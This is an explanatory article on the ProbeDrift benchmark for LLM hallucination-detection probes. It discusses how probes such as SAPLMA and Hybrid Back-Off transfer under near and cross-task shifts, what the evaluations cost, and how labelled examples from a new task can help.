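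If a method fails the leave-one-out test but passes the cross-task test, a researcher should check the result before trusting it, because the cross-task score can depend heavily on the training data. Under exact match, Lookback Lens scored 0.10 on short answers in the leave-one-out test, but 0.40 after training only on SamSum's dialogue summaries, which was higher than its in-distribution score of 0.29. When two more summarisation datasets were added to the training data, it scored −0.03. None of these scores counts as a pass, since MSP scored 0.69 under exact match. If a method still showed this pattern with new seeds and training mixtures, that would suggest that something in the mixed pool was harming it and that the user should find and remove it.

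A method that fails both tests may still be useful on data like its training data, which the in-distribution score measures. If passing means beating MSP, ten of the eleven methods fail both tests on short answers with Llama, and all eleven do with Gemma. A different layer, a different training mixture or better grades might still reveal a signal that transfers.

### A service that grows

Suppose a company uses Llama-3.1-8B to answer short trivia questions and to hold conversations. It has trained SAPLMA on graded answers from several question-answering datasets, and has a person check the answers with the highest uncertainty.

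The company then starts accepting science questions. In the leave-one-out test on SciQ, SAPLMA scored 0.57 and MSP scored 0.58. This test is only an approximation of the company's situation, because ProbeDrift's pool for it includes some summaries and the company has none. Sending answers to the checker in the probe's order would deliver about 57% of the possible gain, so the probe still works, but no better than MSP, which the company could have used without training a probe.

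Next the company adds summaries of news articles, on which the probe would do much worse than it did on science questions. After training on question answering alone, SAPLMA scored 0.12 on XSum and 0.05 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. MSP also did poorly, with −0.13 and 0.10. Even the leave-one-out score on XSum, 0.07, doesn't fit this company's situation, because the training pool for that test already contains graded summaries. Grading its own summaries would help. With 1,800 graded examples from the same dataset, SAPLMA scored 0.32 on XSum and 0.24 on CNN and Daily Mail.

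The company should also keep separate queues for the two tasks. MSP rates longer outputs as more uncertain, so in a shared queue nearly every summary would rank above nearly every trivia answer, and the checker would read mostly summaries. ProbeDrift would not detect this problem because it ranks each dataset separately.

### Surviving the far test without the probe

Hybrid Back-Off (HBO), which combines SAPLMA and MSP, shows that a method can hold up in the cross-task test even if its probe does not transfer. HBO's weight on MSP is R + 0.5, capped at 1, where R is the answer's distance rank among the training answers. HBO ranks the answer by each uncertainty score, scales the ranks to between 0 and 1, and applies the weights to them.

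Take an answer with R = 0.3, so that about 30% of the training answers lie closer to the centre. MSP gets a weight of 0.8 and the probe gets 0.2. If the answer's rank is 0.9 by the probe and 0.4 by MSP, its combined uncertainty is

U = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50

With R = 0.6, the probe would have no weight and U would be 0.40.

The probe has little weight even on familiar data. When new answers come from the same distribution as the training data, R should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Half of the answers then depend on MSP alone, and the probe's weight on the other half averages 0.25, so its average weight overall is about one eighth. That small contribution still helped on short answers with Llama, where HBO scored 0.66 in-distribution, ahead of both SAPLMA (0.63) and MSP (0.57).

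In the leave-one-out test on short answers, HBO scored 0.61 with both language models, which is 0.04 above MSP with Llama and 0.03 below it with Gemma, so the evidence for an advantage is mixed. In the cross-task test, HBO only matched MSP because it hardly used the probe. That avoids the harm a failing probe would do, but it doesn't show that the probe learned anything useful for the new task. A paper that proposes a hybrid should therefore report the probe's weight along with the score.

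HBO's development also shows that a single test can miss a difference between methods. Stacey and colleagues tried a simpler version in which the weight on MSP equals R. With Llama, the two versions tied at 0.57 in the cross-task test because both put almost all the weight on MSP. Only the leave-one-out test separated them, at 0.61 and 0.55.

Falling back on MSP helps only where MSP works. On long answers, HBO's leave-one-out scores were 0.02 with Llama and −0.05 with Gemma. More worryingly, HBO also did poorly on long answers in-distribution, scoring 0.03 with Gemma where SAPLMA scored 0.32, so the fallback discarded useful signal from the probe. Stacey and colleagues designed HBO for short answers and leave long ones to future work.

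HBO also needs the whole test set at once, because it ranks each answer against all the others. A live service, which scores answers as they arrive, could instead rank each one against a stored batch of earlier answers. The ranks would then depend on how closely the questions behind that batch resembled current ones. Stacey and colleagues did not test this approach.

### ProbeDrift's recommendations and their cost

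Stacey and colleagues make five recommendations for future work:

1. Compare against strong baselines, including an unsupervised method that uses token probabilities and a small neural network trained on middle-layer hidden states.
2. Test both near and far shifts, for example with a leave-one-out test and with training on another task.
3. Use test sets that earlier papers have used, instead of building new ones for each paper.
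4. Test both short and long answers.
5. Publish more negative results, showing where methods fail.

Shared test sets would make papers easier to compare, but if everyone develops methods on the same six datasets, those datasets gradually stop being unfamiliar. This has already happened on a small scale, since Stacey and colleagues used SciQ to choose between the two versions of HBO.

The study used 10,000 hours of GPU time for over 2,000 probes, but testing one new method takes far less. Several of ProbeDrift's settings share training data, so a full evaluation needs 16 trained probes per language model: six in-distribution, six for the leave-one-out test, and four for the other three settings. Using five random seeds would bring the total to 80.

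A reduced version, ProbeDriftLight, covers only SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA in the in-distribution, leave-one-out and cross-task settings, and requires seven probes. Stacey and colleagues compared its scores with the full version's for every supervised method and consider it a reliable approximation. The average difference was 0.049 for short answers in the cross-task test and reached 0.093 for long answers in the leave-one-out test.

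A typical difference of 0.093 is small enough for some comparisons but not for others. SAPLMA trailed MSP by 0.22 on short answers in the cross-task test with Llama, and the reduced version would almost certainly detect a gap that large. On long answers in the leave-one-out test, all eleven methods with Llama scored between −0.05 and 0.05, so a difference of 0.093 could put them in any order.

The reduced version is also limited because all three of its datasets are for question answering. Its cross-task test always trains on summaries and tests on questions, but the company in the example needs the opposite. Transfer can depend heavily on direction. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* reports a gap of 0.11 between the two directions. Anyone planning to use a probe on summaries should add at least one summarisation dataset.

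### Objections

A company that only answers trivia questions can reasonably rely on a leave-one-out test alone, so long as it claims no more than that test supports. But it is hard to know that a shift will be near, because a shift within the same task can be as damaging as a change of task. Rathmayr and colleagues found that their probes, whose training data included summaries but no dialogue, generally did worse on another benchmark's summaries than on its dialogue, where AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.80. They conclude that what transfers is "narrower than a shared task label suggests".

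Another objection is that two tests are too few to show how scores change as the shift grows. ProbeDrift's results support this. With Llama, HUQ-SATMD scored 0.59 on short answers in the leave-one-out test and 0.22 in the cross-task test. It scored −0.14 after training on one dataset from the same task, where one might expect a score between the other two. For seven of the eleven methods, that setting gave a lower score than either test, so the two tests do not bound the scores a user will see. This is a reason to run more tests. Training on MedQUAD alone would add one with little extra work, since a single probe then covers all four question-answering datasets.

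The cross-task test also changes many things at once, so a failure doesn't show which change caused it. This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know whether different tasks share a signal of correctness. It matters less to the company adding summaries, because its prompts, lengths and standards of correctness will all change together, and it wants to know whether its probe still works when they do. But the changes in the test have to resemble the ones the company will face. A failure on news summaries, for example, is little evidence about a move from trivia to writing code.

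The strongest practical objection is that transfer may be unnecessary if a user can grade a few answers from the new task and train on those. Chauhan and colleagues found gains from as few as 100 graded answers, although their method doesn't use hidden states.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, combine the two approaches. They train one detector on each source dataset and another on the few labelled questions from the new domain, and then add up the scores:

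score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_T s_T

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of the source detectors, and s_T is the score of the detector trained on the new domain. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. Li and colleagues choose them by how well each detector predicts the new domain's labels. The new detector would have an unfair advantage on examples it was trained on, so they retrain it with part of the labelled data held out and test it on that part.

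With 25 labelled questions, adding the source detectors raised AUROC by 6.8%, and the benefit shrank as the number of labels grew. Transfer is therefore still useful when a few labels are available. Labelling 25 questions also takes more work than the number suggests, because the method puts each question to the language model in several wordings, samples several responses to each wording, and needs a grade for every response.

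For a user who can get such labels, the most relevant test is neither leave-one-out nor cross-task, but one in which the method receives the same small number of labels from the new task. A user with no labels has only the transferred probe, and no way of finding out whether it has failed. Even a modest check takes more grading than one might think. If a probe is useless, its AUROC on m wrong answers and n right ones varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

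√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)]

With 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the standard error of a useless probe's AUROC is 0.058, so the probe would usually score between about 0.39 and 0.61. A hundred graded answers are therefore enough to distinguish a useless probe from one with an AUROC of 0.80, but not reliably from one with 0.60.
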